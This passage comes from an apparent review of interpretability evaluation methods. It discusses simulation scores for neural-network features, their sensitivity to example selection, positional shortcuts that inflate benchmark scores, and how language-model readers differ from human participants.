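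The experiments don't prove that the language models ignored the explanations, and the results may not apply to stronger models. The four models tested had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Explanations helped most on a dataset with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task was harder to solve directly.

People could also answer without using the explanation of the classifier, since anyone can judge a film review without one. Lage and colleagues avoided this by writing rules about fictional aliens. A test with language models needs a similar precaution, or at least a comparison in which the models answer the same questions without an explanation.

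### Simulation scores for features of a network

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use a related measure, the simulation score, for single features, such as those that sparse autoencoders find. One language model receives texts in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature, for example "names of colours". Another uses this description to predict how active the feature will be at each word or word fragment of other texts. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

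Suppose the feature's activations on the words "a dark red wool coat" are 0, 2, 8, 0 and 0. A reader given the description "names of colours" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.97, although the prediction misses the weak response to "dark". A correlation near 0 would mean the description doesn't help predict where the feature is active.

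A high score should reflect both the feature and its description. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much the score also depends on arbitrary choices. They scored features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the intraclass correlation of the simulation score, which is close to 1 if features keep their scores when that part changes and close to 0 if they don't.

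| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Language model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random choice of examples from the same collection | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The score hardly depends on how a description is phrased, which is reassuring. But with a different random choice of examples, a feature's old score barely predicts its new one. The ten best features on one general collection of web text also overlapped with the ten best on another less than chance would predict. Some dependence on the collection is reasonable, since a feature for programming terms may rarely be active in an encyclopedia, but that doesn't explain such a low overlap between two general collections of web text.

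For simulation scores on Pythia, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably attribute a difference in scores to the type of autoencoder if they use one collection of texts and one random choice of examples. The problem is most serious for anyone who picks out individual features. Averages over hundreds of features are steadier because much of the random error cancels out. But the average simulation score still ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the collection, so averages from papers that used different collections aren't comparable.

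### High scores without reading the description

The way researchers select and arrange the texts can also reveal the answers. In the example above, "red" is the middle word. A rule that predicts activity only at the middle word gets the same correlation of 0.97 without using the description.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a random sample of 500 features from the language model GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their scores. In 91% of the texts that activated a feature, the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. Predicting activity only at that position gave an average correlation of 0.73.

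The same pattern affects another test, called fuzzing, in which a language model sees a text with some words marked and must say whether they fit the description. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models, which had the descriptions, averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store which words were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from code. If the marks in the texts that don't activate the feature were placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880, and its advantage would no longer be statistically significant. But a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, and it doesn't depend on where they are in those texts.

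An older OpenAI benchmark lists each neuron's most strongly activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts and none in the rest gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from descriptions. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, which gives it some advantage.

These rules show that a high score is possible without the description, but not that language models get their scores this way. Few of the stored fuzzing items can test whether they do, because the middle-word rule nearly always gives the right answer. On the 16 items per language model where the rule was wrong, the language models rarely followed it.

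Chen also tested whether descriptions matter when the position of the strongest activation provides no clue. He cut texts at random points and compared each feature's own description with another feature's. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones. An open language model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both models used the descriptions. Swapping descriptions is an easy check that could accompany any score of this kind, including scores for trees and formulas.

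### From machine readers to people

Even if a language model does use the description, people may not find it easy. There is little evidence on this. *ConSim*, by Poché and colleagues, cites a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues in which results from language models tended to agree with those from human participants. But it adds that there is no proof people would rank its explanation methods in the same order as language models do.

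Valerie Chen and colleagues introduced SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). For each task, they trained a program on the information a person would see, including the explanation, and measured how often it answered correctly. The results helped them identify explanations that were useful to people. But a program's success shows only that the information contains the answer, and people may still fail to find or use it. If a well-trained program fails, the explanation probably lacks the needed information, so the method is better at ruling out explanations than at proving that one is easy to understand.

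Earlier experiments with people give further reasons for caution. GPT-4o did about equally well with a small tree and with linear regression, but in the operation-count study by Friedler and colleagues, people did better with trees than with logistic regression. The models and questions differed, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but multiplication is probably easier for a language model than for a person working on paper.

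In the timed experiments with rules and trees, larger models mostly slowed people down without making them significantly less accurate. A language model is scored only on its share of correct answers, so the score may miss the main effect of size on people. The score can also fall where a patient person would succeed, as it did when 12 features all contributed to a prediction.

Layout also matters to people, who strongly preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in text. The language models in these tests received only text. SmartAdditive, one of the new models in the search by Singh and colleagues, prints a curved effect as a long table of intervals. A language model can look up the right row, but a person might learn more from a graph.

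Language models also differ from human readers in background knowledge. They are trained on a great deal of medical text, so a model's success with a medical rule may be weak evidence that a patient could follow it.

Comparing people and language models directly would be fairly simple. Researchers could print the 16 known models that Singh and colleagues tested, ask both groups the same questions about them, and see whether both find the same models easy. They could then repeat this with drawn trees and graphs for the human participants and record how long each answer takes.
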